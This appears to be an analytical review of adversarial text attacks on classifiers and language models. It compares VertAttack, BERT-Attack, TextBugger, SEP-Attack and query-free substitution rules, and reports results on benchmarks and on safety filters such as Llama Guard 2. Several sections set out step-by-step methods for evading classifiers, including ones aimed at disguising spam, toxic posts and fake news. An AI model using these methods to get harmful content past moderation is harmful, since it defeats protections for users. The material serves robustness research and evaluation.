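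That test should include a version that deletes the four words. If deletion lowers the other models' accuracy as much as vertical writing does, then VertAttack transfers because it hides words, and the vertical layout only keeps them readable to people. If vertical writing lowers accuracy more than deletion, the stray letters must be misleading the other models too. As a second control, four random words could be written vertically to show how much the choice of words matters.

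### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full comparison. The closest match is *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (2024), which also uses Rotten Tomatoes, ready-trained classifiers and attacks from the TextAttack library. It covers the same three models plus XLNet and DistilBERT, a smaller, faster version of BERT. But TextAttack's recipes do not include VertAttack, so a study that relies on the library for its attacks can check the results for word substitutions and misspellings but not for vertical writing.

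Li and colleagues found that vertical text sharply lowers the accuracy of large language models on several classification tasks. This supports the idea that vertical writing harms many kinds of model, but it does not establish whether the vertical attack transfers better than the other two.

Repeating the experiment would take little compute, since the models are small and the reviews short. The repeat should use more candidates per word in BERT-Attack than TextAttack's reduced default, because that default would probably make the attack look weaker than it did in 2024.

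## What Rotten Tomatoes and other benchmarks can show

Pang and Lee created the Rotten Tomatoes dataset for an experiment in *Seeing stars* (2005). They wanted to predict how many stars a critic had given a film, partly by counting the positive sentences in the review. To avoid labelling sentences by hand, they downloaded 10,662 short extracts from the Rotten Tomatoes website and labelled each one with the site's verdict on the whole review. They then trained a simple classifier on the extracts to recognize positive sentences.

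The Rotten Tomatoes dataset, also known as MR (for "movie reviews"), has 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative extracts, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"*. Rusert gives their average length as 21 words, while Li and colleagues give it as 32 in the TextBugger paper, perhaps because they split the text into words differently.

Each label describes the critic's opinion of the film, which the extract may not fully express. Borderline reviews add more uncertainty. Pang and Lee quote the website's explanation that a rating of 2.5 stars out of 4 is always negative for some critics but sometimes positive for others.

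Readers in Rusert's study agreed with the label on 81 of 100 unaltered reviews. The agreement rate for the whole dataset could be from about 72% to 88%. BERT and RoBERTa score 85.4% and 88.6%, so they match the labels about as well as people do. Some of the correct answers that an attack overturns are therefore probably for reviews whose labels were already doubtful.

### Few words to change

A one-sentence review may express its opinion in only one or two words, so an attacker can flip the label with very few changes. However, each change affects a large share of the text. One word is nearly 5% of a 21-word review but less than 0.5% of an average IMDB review.

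Xu and colleagues measured the damage from changing a single word. They attacked a recurrent network with TextFooler and with HotFlip, the white-box attack.

| Reviews | Average words | Training examples | Accuracy before | TextFooler, one word | HotFlip, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 22 | 8,000 | 78.8% | 49.9% | 30.1% |
| Yelp, up to 50 words | 34 | 407,000 | 96.8% | 86.5% | 92.5% |
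| Yelp, up to 200 words | 82 | 2 million | 97.9% | 93.8% | 90.8% |

Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The shorter Yelp reviews are only 12 words longer than the film reviews, yet TextFooler cut accuracy on them by 10 points, compared with 29 on the film reviews. Xu and colleagues suggest that the Yelp classifiers also benefited from far more training examples and from blunter language. Restaurant customers tend to use words such as "awesome" and "awful", while film critics describe more and judge less openly. The experiment does not separate these causes, but all of them make Rotten Tomatoes an easy dataset to attack.

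### Short reviews and long ones

TextBugger did slightly better on long reviews than on short ones when Li and colleagues gave it white-box access. The word counts below are calculated from average lengths of 32 words for the short reviews and 216 for the long ones.

| Model | Rotten Tomatoes: success | Words changed | IMDB: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 6.1% (about 2) | 95.2% | 4.9% (about 11) |
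| Convolutional network | 85.1% | 9.8% (about 3) | 90.5% | 4.2% (about 9) |
| Recurrent network | 80.2% | 10.2% (about 3) | 86.7% | 6.9% (about 15) |

A long review contains more evidence for the right label, so TextBugger had to change three to five times as many words as in a short one. It could make these extra edits because, as Li and colleagues found, they barely lowered the sentence similarity of longer texts.

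Text length also made little difference to transfer. Across the 21 combinations of source and target in the transfer test, TextBugger's average success rate was 24.0% on the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 22.7% on the longer IMDB reviews. This makes it less likely that short texts alone explain why BERT-Attack and TextFooler transferred better on sentence pairs than on film reviews.

Length matters much more when the attacker can make only a few queries. *SEP-Attack* gives success rates against BERT under such limits.

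| Attack | Queries allowed | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100 | 47.1% | 7.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 100 | 37.8% | 16.5% |
| TextBugger | 100 | 45.9% | 13.6% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 99.1% |

Long reviews are the hardest texts for the first three attacks. Ranking every word of a 216-word review takes more than 200 queries, so an attack limited to 100 queries can run out before it changes anything. SEP-Attack avoids this problem by searching on other models, and long reviews are the easiest texts for it because they allow more changes. Its limit appears to be 15% of the words, which would allow about 3 changes in a short review and 32 in a long one.

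### VertAttack on five datasets

Besides Rotten Tomatoes, Rusert tested VertAttack on AG News, SST-2 (a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), CoLA and QNLI. In CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, the classifier decides whether a sentence is grammatical. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table averages the results over three classifiers, or four for CoLA.

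| Dataset | Average words | Labels | Accuracy before | Same-model drop | Transfer drop | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 4 | 94.4% | 83 points | 40 points | 54.5% |
| SST-2 | 20 | 2 | 93.0% | 80 points | 41 points | 52.1% |
| CoLA | 8 | 2 | 83.1% | 74 points | 51 points | 32.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 21 | 2 | 86.3% | 71 points | 39 points | 47.0% |
| QNLI | 28 | 2 | 89.4% | 56 points | 25 points | 64.4% |

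VertAttack's same-model accuracy drop is 9 points larger on AG News than on CoLA, but the attack removes about the same share of correct answers on both (88% and 89%).

The number of labels affects how far accuracy can fall in a transfer attack, because guessing is right about half the time with two labels but only a quarter of the time with four. If A is the accuracy before the attack, T the accuracy after transfer and c the accuracy of guessing, then

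share of useful accuracy lost = (A − T) / (A − c).

Transferred attacks reduced accuracy by 39 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 40 points on AG News. The classifiers lost all their accuracy above chance on Rotten Tomatoes, but only about 57% of it on AG News.

On AG News, unlike on Rotten Tomatoes, VertAttack's transfer depended heavily on the source model, which the average does not show. Texts made on BERT and ALBERT left RoBERTa with 25.9% and 31.2% accuracy, close to guessing, while texts made on RoBERTa left BERT with 86.9% and ALBERT with 79.3%. One possible reason is that the padding around the vertical words was enough to fool RoBERTa, while BERT's tokenizer discards it.

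CoLA shows the largest transfer drop, but it is a poor test of this attack because a sentence that ends in a row of loose letters looks ungrammatical to a program that reads line by line. Eight of the twelve transfer results lie between 31.6% and 33.7%. Classifiers would score in that range if they labelled every altered sentence ungrammatical and about a third of the originals were ungrammatical.

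QNLI was the hardest dataset for VertAttack. Rusert let the attack change only one of the two texts and expects changing both to do more damage. But a second, unchanged text does not always protect a classifier. BERT-Attack also changed only one sentence of each MNLI pair, yet its altered texts transferred better there than on film reviews, perhaps because some edits changed the correct label.

### The overlap with SST-2

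VertAttack's results on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes are similar, but the two datasets contain largely the same sentences. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues built the treebank behind SST-2 from Pang and Lee's 10,662 Rotten Tomatoes extracts, as described in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They restored the capital letters and removed leftover web code and text in other languages. A parser then split about 1,100 extracts into several sentences, which brought the total to 11,855.

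Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 differ mainly in their labels. The Rotten Tomatoes labels follow the website, which counted each review as positive or negative. For SST, three online workers rated each sentence, and each phrase within it, on a slider from very negative to very positive. Socher and colleagues found that readers could consider many of the sentences neutral, and SST-2, the two-label version, leaves those out. This probably helps explain why BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa score 92% to 94% on SST-2 but only 85% to 89% on Rotten Tomatoes.

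The SST-2 result therefore suggests that VertAttack's strength does not depend on doubtful labels. It is weak evidence that the attack works on other kinds of writing, and AG News is a better test of that. The overlap between SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes can also spoil an experiment that combines them, because the training data from one may include test sentences from the other.

### What 1,000 reviews and three classifiers can establish

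The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n texts is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

An accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 reviews has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so chance could easily move the result by about 3 points in either direction.

Rusert's 1,000 reviews do not appear to be a random sample, although Rusert describes them as one. TensorFlow's *rotten_tomatoes* page lists a test set of 1,066 reviews. If half are positive, there are 533 with each label. Always guessing the more common label in Rusert's sample is right 53.3% of the time, so exactly 533 of the 1,000 reviews have that label. A random draw from the test set would almost never include every review with one label, but taking the first 1,000 from a file sorted by label would. All three attacks were tested on the same reviews, so this does not favour any of them. However, a second sample from the same test set would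 add almost no new reviews.

The choice of models creates much more uncertainty than the choice of reviews. BERT-Attack's six transfer results range from 47.3% to 79.0% on the same 1,000 texts, depending on the source and target models. Testing more reviews would not narrow that range. The three models also share a basic design, so their results provide little evidence about character-based classifiers or much larger language models.

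Papers that use the same dataset may not be running the same test. Before any attack, BERT scores 96.7% on Rotten Tomatoes in *SEP-Attack* and 85.4% in Rusert's paper. A convolutional network scores 94.6% in *SEP-Attack* and 78.1% in the TextBugger paper. One possible explanation is that some of the test reviews in *SEP-Attack* were also in the training data. This could happen by accident, because research teams often split the dataset themselves, as Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each did.

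### Fixed sets of attacked texts

Another approach is to attack the texts once and test every model on the same altered texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* for five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, draws on 14 methods, including TextBugger, BERT-Attack and TextFooler, as well as examples that people wrote.

For the word-level attacks, the researchers altered texts to fool BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered text only if all three misclassified it and no more than 15% of its words had changed. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

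The table gives success rates before and after this filtering. RTE, like MNLI, is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP is the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Task | TextBugger: before | After | BERT-Attack: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 8.9% | 39.8% | 4.0% |
| MNLI | 69.4% | 8.9% | 65.0% | 2.6% |
| RTE | 85.9% | 10.0% | 72.1% | 5.6% |
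| QNLI | 82.5% | 5.9% | 60.5% | 2.7% |
| QQP | 57.9% | 5.9% | 43.7% | 0.8% |

TextBugger beats BERT-Attack on every task, both before and after filtering, whereas Rusert found the opposite on Rotten Tomatoes. The difference is especially surprising on SST-2, because its sentences come from the same reviews as Rotten Tomatoes. Different attack settings are a likely cause, since limits on the attacks strongly affect their success rates.

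Wang and colleagues first filtered the texts with automatic checks for transfer and for the share of words changed, which removed 60% to 80% of them. People then rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the rest, or only about 10% to 28% of the original total. Wang and colleagues summarize this by stating that around 90% of the texts changed the meaning or misled people, but much of that 90% consists of texts that failed to transfer or changed too many words, whether or not people could still read them correctly.

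AdvGLUE leaves out CoLA because no well-defined automatic attacks existed for it. Changing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical and so change its correct label.

The 2021 models did badly on the finished benchmark. A large BERT averaged 33.7%, compared with 85.8% on ordinary GLUE, and the best model, DeBERTa, averaged 60.9%, compared with 92.7%. BERT scored 33.0% on the film-review sentences, which is worse than guessing but less surprising given that the filter had selected texts that fooled a BERT model.

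AdvGLUE's fixed set of texts makes it easy to compare models, but every test on it is a transfer attack. A model that resists these texts may still fail against an attack that queries it directly. The ranking of attacks also depends on the model. Large BERT scored lower on TextBugger's typos (32.0%) than on BERT-Attack's word substitutions (45.2%), while DeBERTa scored higher on the typos (74.9%) than on the word substitutions (68.0%). AdvGLUE has no vertical text, so it cannot show where VertAttack would rank.

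### Which benchmarks researchers use now

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still rely heavily on the older datasets. *RedHerring Attack* (2025), which tests attack detectors, uses AG News, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2. The last three contain film reviews, and Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 share most of their sentences. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a detector, uses AG News, IMDB and Yelp, with median lengths of 44, 161 and 152 words. These datasets cover longer texts and more subjects, but still leave out spam and abuse detection, where attackers have most reason to evade a classifier.

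*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tests those uses more directly. Its attack is designed to disguise spam, hateful or offensive posts, toxic comments and fake news, and it leaves harmless texts unchanged. This is closer to what a real attacker wants than getting bad film reviews classified as good ones.

Such data raises a new problem because two systems may define harmful text differently. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) describes attacks built against BERT and RoBERTa models and then tried on Llama Guard 2, a safety filter. On the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments, only 1.8% to 3.1% of the attacks transferred. But Llama Guard 2 had recognized only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before the attacks, because its categories do not cover ordinary rudeness. That left few correct answers to overturn, so the low transfer rate does not show that the filter is robust.

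Checking the meaning of altered texts can also change transfer results a great deal. *DecisionRobust* (2026) generated altered texts against one model, Jev, and tested them unchanged on five others. In one test format, each of the five models was fooled by at least one altered version of 65% to 78% of the SST-2 sentences. When only altered texts that passed a meaning check counted, the range fell to 17% to 39%. This drop is much larger than the standard error of each figure, which is 5 to 7 points with only 50 sentences.

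## Attacks built to transfer, and large language models as targets

BERT-Attack, TextBugger and VertAttack each tune a text to one source model, so any success against other models is incidental. An attacker who expects little or no access to the target can instead design the attack to transfer. Two research teams have done this for word substitution, both by attacking several source models at once.

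### Averaging several models

Yuan and colleagues, who compared 63 models to find out what drives transfer, also combined some of them into ensembles. They averaged the raw outputs of the models in each ensemble and ran an ordinary word substitution attack on the average. An edit that exploits a peculiarity of one model hardly changes the average, so the search tends to select edits that affect most of the models.

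The choice of members matters, because several similar models add little to one another. Yuan and colleagues chose them with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of models, all of the same size. It then merges two sets that score well, draws a new set at random from the merged one, and sometimes swaps one model for another. After many rounds, good combinations dominate. The score of a set S is

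f(S) = average over targets t of [ max over s in S of ( min over attacks a of r(s, t, a) ) ],

where r(s, t, a) is the share of texts made on source s with attack a that fool target t. For each target, the formula picks the member that transfers best to it, judging each member by the weaker of two attacks. A model never counts as its own source.

With the PWWS transfer rates on AG News as a rough guide, ELMo and BERT-family models make a good pair, because each transfers well to targets that the other doesn't. Taking the better of their two rates for each type of target (word-based, character-based, ELMo and BERT-type) gives an average of about 45%. Pairing ELMo with word-based GloVe models gives about 41%, mainly because neither transfers well to BERT-type models.

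The score only approximates what the attacker wants, because it rates the ensemble's members one by one while the attack uses their average. Yuan and colleagues still found that the algorithm's ensembles usually transferred better than those a senior researcher chose by hand, especially when the ensembles were small. Using more than six models brought little further gain.

### Replacement rules that need no queries

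Attacking an ensemble still means running a search for every new text. Yuan and colleagues condensed the results into a list of rules, such as replacing "toilet" with "bathroom" in a negative review. To score a rule, they made the replacement in every training text where it applied and measured how far the ensemble moved towards a wrong answer:

score = average of (fall in the right label's output + rise in the other labels' outputs).

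An attacker who has the list looks up the words of a text and makes the highest-scoring replacements first, continuing until 30% of the words have changed, or about six words in a Rotten Tomatoes review. Because the attacker never queries the target, they can't tell when the label has flipped, so they change the full 30% in every text.

The table gives success rates on Rotten Tomatoes. PWWS and the genetic attack query the target directly.

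| Target | Rules from the ensemble | Rules from word counts | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| Recurrent network | 95.3% | 87.3% | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| Convolutional network | 89.1% | 84.3% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |
| Average queries, all models | 0 | 0 | 98 | 131 |

The average of 87.7% mostly reflects older networks, which make up 60 of the 63 models. Against BERT, the rules did 20 points worse than PWWS. On AG News, however, the rules matched PWWS almost exactly, with 69.0% compared with 69.1% over all models and 33.0% compared with 33.2% on BERT.

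The 63 models appear to include the six used to produce the rules, which would inflate the average slightly. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem on SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, by testing a new set of rules on three models that had not been used to make them. The rules succeeded 68% to 74% of the time, about as often as TextFooler did with 24 queries per text.

### Why the rules expose quirks of the training data

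The "word counts" column comes from rules that Yuan and colleagues made without any neural network. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance. It is usually the logarithm of

p(w, z) / (p(w) × p(z)),

where p(w, z) is the probability of finding word w with label z. A rule scores well if the original word is typical of the right label and its synonym is typical of another.

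The published scores make it possible to calculate how each word divides between the two labels in the training reviews.

| Replacement | Used on | Original word: share in positive reviews | New word: share in positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| toilet → bathroom | negative reviews | 0% | 100% |
| excruciating → harrowing | negative reviews | 0% | 86% |
| routine → everyday | negative reviews | 5% | 100% |
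| brilliant → brainy | positive reviews | 81% | 0% |
| web → network | positive reviews | 100% | 0% |

Some of these differences reflect real usage. Critics praise "harrowing" films and complain about "excruciating" ones. Other differences, such as the one between "bathroom" and "toilet", are unrelated to a film's quality. Each of these words probably occurs in only a few training reviews, which all happened to have the same label. Any model trained on those reviews can learn the same accidental association, whatever its design, so a text that exploits it can fool many models at once.

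The counting rules reached 79.0% on Rotten Tomatoes, so an attacker can get most of the effect of the ensemble's rules without a source model. They did much worse on AG News, reaching 39.6% compared with 69.0% for the ensemble's rules. BERT probably resists both kinds of rules better because its initial training on a large body of text gives it other evidence that "toilet" and "bathroom" are alike.

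For the same reason, the 87.7% probably overstates how often the rules would fool the classifier of a company that labels its own reviews. The rules and all 63 models came from the same standard training set, and the company's data would have different accidental patterns.

Some rules also change the meaning. Replacing "average" with "mediocre" turns a lukewarm word into a criticism. In one news item that fooled all 63 models, "Nortel Networks Corp." became "Nortel Web Corp.", which is no longer the company's name.

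### How SEP-Attack works

*SEP-Attack* keeps the idea of an ensemble but searches afresh for each text and prepares several versions of it. To attack BERT, it uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional network as sources. The attacker does the following:

1. Choose four sets of weights for the source models, so that each set trusts different models.
2. For one set of weights, rank the words by how far the weighted score falls when each is missing. Replace them with the most damaging synonyms until 20% of the words have changed.
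3. Put original words back, starting with those that matter least to the attack, until the change is within 15% of the words.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times for each set of weights, which gives about 40 altered texts.
5. Estimate which of these will transfer best, and submit the top ten to the target.

The weighted score in step 2 is the sum of the source models' margins, each multiplied by that model's weight. A model's margin is the probability it gives the right label minus the probability it gives the most probable wrong label. The search keeps lowering this score after the source models give the wrong answer, whereas TextFooler and BERT-Attack stop at texts that barely fool their source model.

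Step 1 uses a determinantal point process, a way of drawing a random subset that favours variety. The attacker first generates many random weight vectors, each with one number per source model. A table K holds the dot product of every pair of vectors. The chance of drawing a subset E is proportional to

det(K_E),

the determinant of the part of K that belongs to E. This determinant is small when the vectors point in similar directions and large when they point in different ones.

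For example, with two source models, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) both favour the first model, and their determinant is 0.01. The weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) favour different models, and their determinant is 0.64. The process is therefore 64 times as likely to draw the second pair.

Step 5 rests on a finding from image attacks that a change is more likely to transfer to other models if small variations of it also work. SEP-Attack swaps a few of the changed words for their nearest synonyms and averages the source models' margins over the resulting texts. A low average suggests that the attack does not depend on one exact wording. For a 21-word review, however, the published settings test only one such variation.

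These two refinements add little. With random weights instead of the determinantal process, success against BERT on AG News fell from 58.8% to 57.3%. Without the selection step, it was 58.4%. Chance could produce such gaps on 500 texts. On Yelp, the full attack's success rate is 99.1% in the comparison of versions but 93.0% in both the main results and the tests of individual settings. Measured from 93.0%, using random weights lowered success by 3.3 points and skipping the selection step lowered it by 0.3. Most of the attack's strength must come from the longer search, the four source models and the ten tries.

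### SEP-Attack's results and what "budget" means

The table gives success rates. The two columns before the last show other transfer attacks on BERT, one that uses the rules of Yuan and colleagues and one that runs TextFooler on an ensemble. The last column shows BBA, which queries BERT up to 100 times.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack: BERT | Recurrent | Convolutional | Rules: BERT | TextFooler on ensemble: BERT | BBA: BERT |
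|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 70.2% | 78.5% | 75.9% | 38.0% | 19.1% | 61.7% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 22.4% | 12.7% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 93.6% | 82.9% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 44.0% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 25.9% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

The rules fooled BERT 38.0% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes here, compared with 58.3% in their original test. The original test allowed changes to 30% of the words, while this one allowed 15%.

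SEP-Attack has a budget of 10 in these results and the query-based attacks have a budget of 100, but these budgets count different things. SEP-Attack's budget is the number of finished texts the attacker may submit, and the attack succeeds if any of the ten works. It excludes the much larger number of queries to the four source models. For TextFooler or BBA, every query to the target counts, including those used only to rank the words.

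Ten tries give an attack an advantage over the single try used in most transfer tests. If the tries were independent, each would need to succeed only 11% of the time to reach 70.2% overall. But the tries are versions of the same text, so the true rate per try is probably much higher. The main results do not include that rate. TextFooler normally produces one altered text, so its ensemble version may not have benefited from the other nine tries.

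The limit of 100 queries also puts the query-based attacks at a disadvantage. *LBA* reports that TextFooler needs more than 100 queries on average on all four datasets. It also tests TextFooler on BERT with larger budgets, which allows a rough comparison.

| Dataset | Queries TextFooler needs on average | TextFooler, 100 queries | TextFooler, larger budget | SEP-Attack, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
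| Rotten Tomatoes | 110 | 47.1% | 73.2% (150) | 70.2% |
| AG News | 255 | 18.8% | 55.9% (300) | 58.8% |
| Yelp | 406 | 14.8% | 80.1% (600) | 93.0% |
| IMDB | 733 | 7.1% | 75.0% (1,000) | 99.1% |

With enough queries, TextFooler catches up on the two datasets of short texts. The two papers trained or chose their BERT classifiers separately, but their results with 100 queries are close, at 47.1% and 51.9% on Rotten Tomatoes, and 18.8% and 16.1% on AG News.

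SEP-Attack keeps a clear lead on long reviews, though it may change more words in them. Its 15% limit allows about 32 changes in an IMDB review, while TextFooler changed 5.4% of the words, or about 12. Some of SEP-Attack's replacements are also doubtful, such as "adequate performances" for "good performances" and "disproved" for "challenged" in one IMDB review. The paper doesn't test how readers label the altered reviews, so the 99.1% may include reviews whose opinion changed.

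The attack also worked on two commercial sentiment services in a test with 100 Yelp reviews. It fooled Google Cloud 75.3% of the time, about twice the rate of the best query-based attack (37.1%). On Alibaba Cloud, it led by only 64.1% to 59.8%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few reviews.

Training BERT on attacked texts gave partial protection. Success on AG News fell from 58.8% to 33.3%, but on IMDB it was still 85.4%.

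Large language models resisted SEP-Attack better than BERT did. Each large language model was prompted to classify the text, and the attack used the same four small classifiers as sources.

| Target | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

The replacement rules fooled these three models only 12% to 22% of the time. That fits the idea that the rules depend on chance patterns in one training set, since nobody had trained these models specifically on the AG News or Yelp labels. All three models date from 2022 to 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

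### Vertical text and large language models

In 2024, Li and colleagues (a different team from those behind BERT-Attack and TextBugger) tested vertical writing on 12 language models. VertAttack's greedy search would have taken too much computation on such large models, so they had GPT-4o mini choose the most important words. They wrote four words vertically in each text, or two in CoLA's short sentences, and submitted each text once. As in a transfer attack, the texts were therefore not tuned to most of the models that received them.

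On 100 Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the average accuracy of the 12 models fell from 90.4% to 56.7%. GPT-4o did best, falling from 90% to 65%, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did worst, falling from 86% to 42%. Size gave little protection, as the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored only 46%.

These averages hide a strong bias towards one label. Li and colleagues counted one model's answers on 100 sentences from SST-2.

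| Correct label | Right before | Right with vertical words |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (54 sentences) | 49 (91%) | 13 (24%) |
| Positive (46 sentences) | 43 (93%) | 39 (85%) |

The model called 80 of the 100 altered sentences positive. It apparently missed the critical words and defaulted to a positive label, so its accuracy on the positive sentences hardly fell. Results on toxic comments show the same pattern. The model recognized only 28% of the toxic comments, down from 86%, but still accepted nearly all the harmless ones. VertAttack's transfer results may reflect the same kind of default.

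The 24% comes from only 54 sentences, so the true figure could be from about 15% to 37%. Li and colleagues do not name the model, and neither count matches a row in their main results. The direction of the effect is still clear, because all 12 models lost accuracy on all five datasets.

Accuracy fell as more words were set vertically, then levelled off. Once the words that carry the opinion are vertical, the rest of the sentence gives the model little information about the label. In one example, Llama 3.1 strongly associated "miserable" with the negative label when the word was horizontal, but only very weakly when its letters were stacked.

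Prompting a model to think step by step rarely changed its accuracy by more than a few points. The two Llama 3 models gained 9 and 11 points on Rotten Tomatoes but still reached only about 55%. Stating in the prompt that some words were vertical also helped a little, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy on SST-2 by 2 points and GPT-4's on Rotten Tomatoes by 8.

Worked examples were much more effective. Three examples of how to reassemble the words brought GPT-4 and GPT-4o close to their normal accuracy. They also raised accuracy on SST-2 by 15 points for GPT-3.5, around 15 for Llama 3.1 and around 19 for Gemma 2, a small Google model. The models could therefore rebuild vertical words to some extent but did not do so unprompted. A website would need to know which layout to expect before it could write such examples.

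Nobody appears to have repeated this test on newer models. The failure of step-by-step prompts is weak evidence about newer models, because many of them have been trained specifically to reason at length. The closest recent study, *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Vertically Written Japanese Text* (2025), gave models images of Japanese pages. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 seemed to follow the reading order but misread more characters in vertical than in horizontal text. Further training on vertical pages improved the open models considerably. However, vertical writing is normal in Japanese, and reading a page of it from an image is a different task from finding a few stacked English words in a line of characters.

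### Word substitutions against language models

Attackers who can query a language model directly do better than those who rely on transfer. *LBA* gives success rates for attacks that see only the predicted label and can make up to 50 queries per text on Rotten Tomatoes and 200 on Yelp.

| Target | Rotten Tomatoes: success | Words changed | Yelp: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
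| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o (a small version) | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

The two open models were about as easy to fool as BERT on short reviews and harder to fool on long ones. GPT-4o was the most resistant on both and took more changes to fool.

More changes also make it more likely that a review's opinion has changed. Ten volunteers labelled 50 Rotten Tomatoes reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT, and they gave the original label only 70.4% of the time. For four other attacks, the figure was 62.8% to 67.5%. GPT-4o's labels for such reviews matched the originals at similar rates, which suggests that the edits altered the meaning for people as well. On IMDB, where LBA changes a much smaller share of the words, the volunteers gave the original label 90.6% of the time.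 LBA changed more words in the Rotten Tomatoes reviews it altered to fool GPT-4o than in those the volunteers read, so many of GPT-4o's "errors" there may have been reasonable answers.

A language model can also give an answer that is not on the list of labels, such as "happy" when the list has "joy" but not "happy". *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transfer attack for this situation. The attacker asks the target to label 50 texts, then groups the texts and their labels into three clusters by meaning and trains a small classifier to predict the cluster. The attacker then replaces words with synonyms to push each text towards the cluster farthest from it, and submits the result to the target.

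| Target | Emotions in tweets: one try | Five tries | Film reviews, five labels: one try | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 80.7% |

The newer model, GPT-4.1, was easier to fool on both datasets. But these success rates can't be compared directly with those from two-label tasks, because any change of label counts as a success, even from "positive" to "very positive". Neighbouring labels are easy to confuse even without an attack. The number of tries also leaves out the 50 preparatory queries.

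Having GPT-4o paraphrase each text before classification reduced the one-try success rate against GPT-4o from 40.8% to 21.4% on tweets, but only from 32.0% to 26.5% on film reviews. A warning in the prompt helped less on the tweets and about as much on the reviews.

Further training may protect a language model better. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested word substitutions with a limit of 100 queries per text. They describe models that follow a bare instruction as highly vulnerable and a model trained on the task as robust. Their attack searches for words that together keep the label stable, then replaces those first. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", for example, it selects "great" and "character" because the label rarely changes while both remain.

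### Do misspellings or word substitutions do more harm?

In the Charmer study's direct attacks on Llama 2, TextFooler beat the older misspelling attacks, but Charmer's own typos beat TextFooler.

Neither kind of attack did much damage when transferred to fact-checking systems. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) altered 500 political claims using RoBERTa as the source model. They submitted the altered claims to three systems that search the web and have a language model judge whether each claim is true, and to one older system that matches keywords. CLARE is a word-level attack that masks part of a text and has a language model fill the gap.

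| Attack | Main kind of change | Three systems with language models | Older system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | words | 1.2% to 3.1% | 23.9% |
| CLARE | words | 0.5% to 3.9% | 26.6% |
| TextBugger | mostly letters | 0.0% to 2.8% | 23.0% |
| DeepWordBug | letters | 0.2% to 2.0% | 10.8% |

Word substitutions did slightly better, but gaps of one or two points amount to only a few claims. The test also limited each attack to ten queries, fewer than it would take to rank the words of an average claim, and required altered claims to pass a check for correct grammar and readability, which probably rejected many misspellings. A system that looks up evidence also depends less on individual words than a sentiment classifier does.

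Two studies that changed text at random, without searching for weak points, disagree about whether word-level or character-level changes are worse. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that synonyms disturbed a language model's marking of students' answers more than typos did. In the errors the researchers examined, the synonym had changed the meaning or spoiled the grammar, so a lower mark was not always a mistake.

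In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typos lowered accuracy on several question-answering tasks, while filler words made little difference. Swapping letters lowered the accuracy of models with 70 billion parameters by 13 points on mathematical word problems, but their accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage, the task closest to classification, stayed stable. Extra reasoning did not restore accuracy, and GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard typos with its thinking mode on, 1.6 times as much as with it off.
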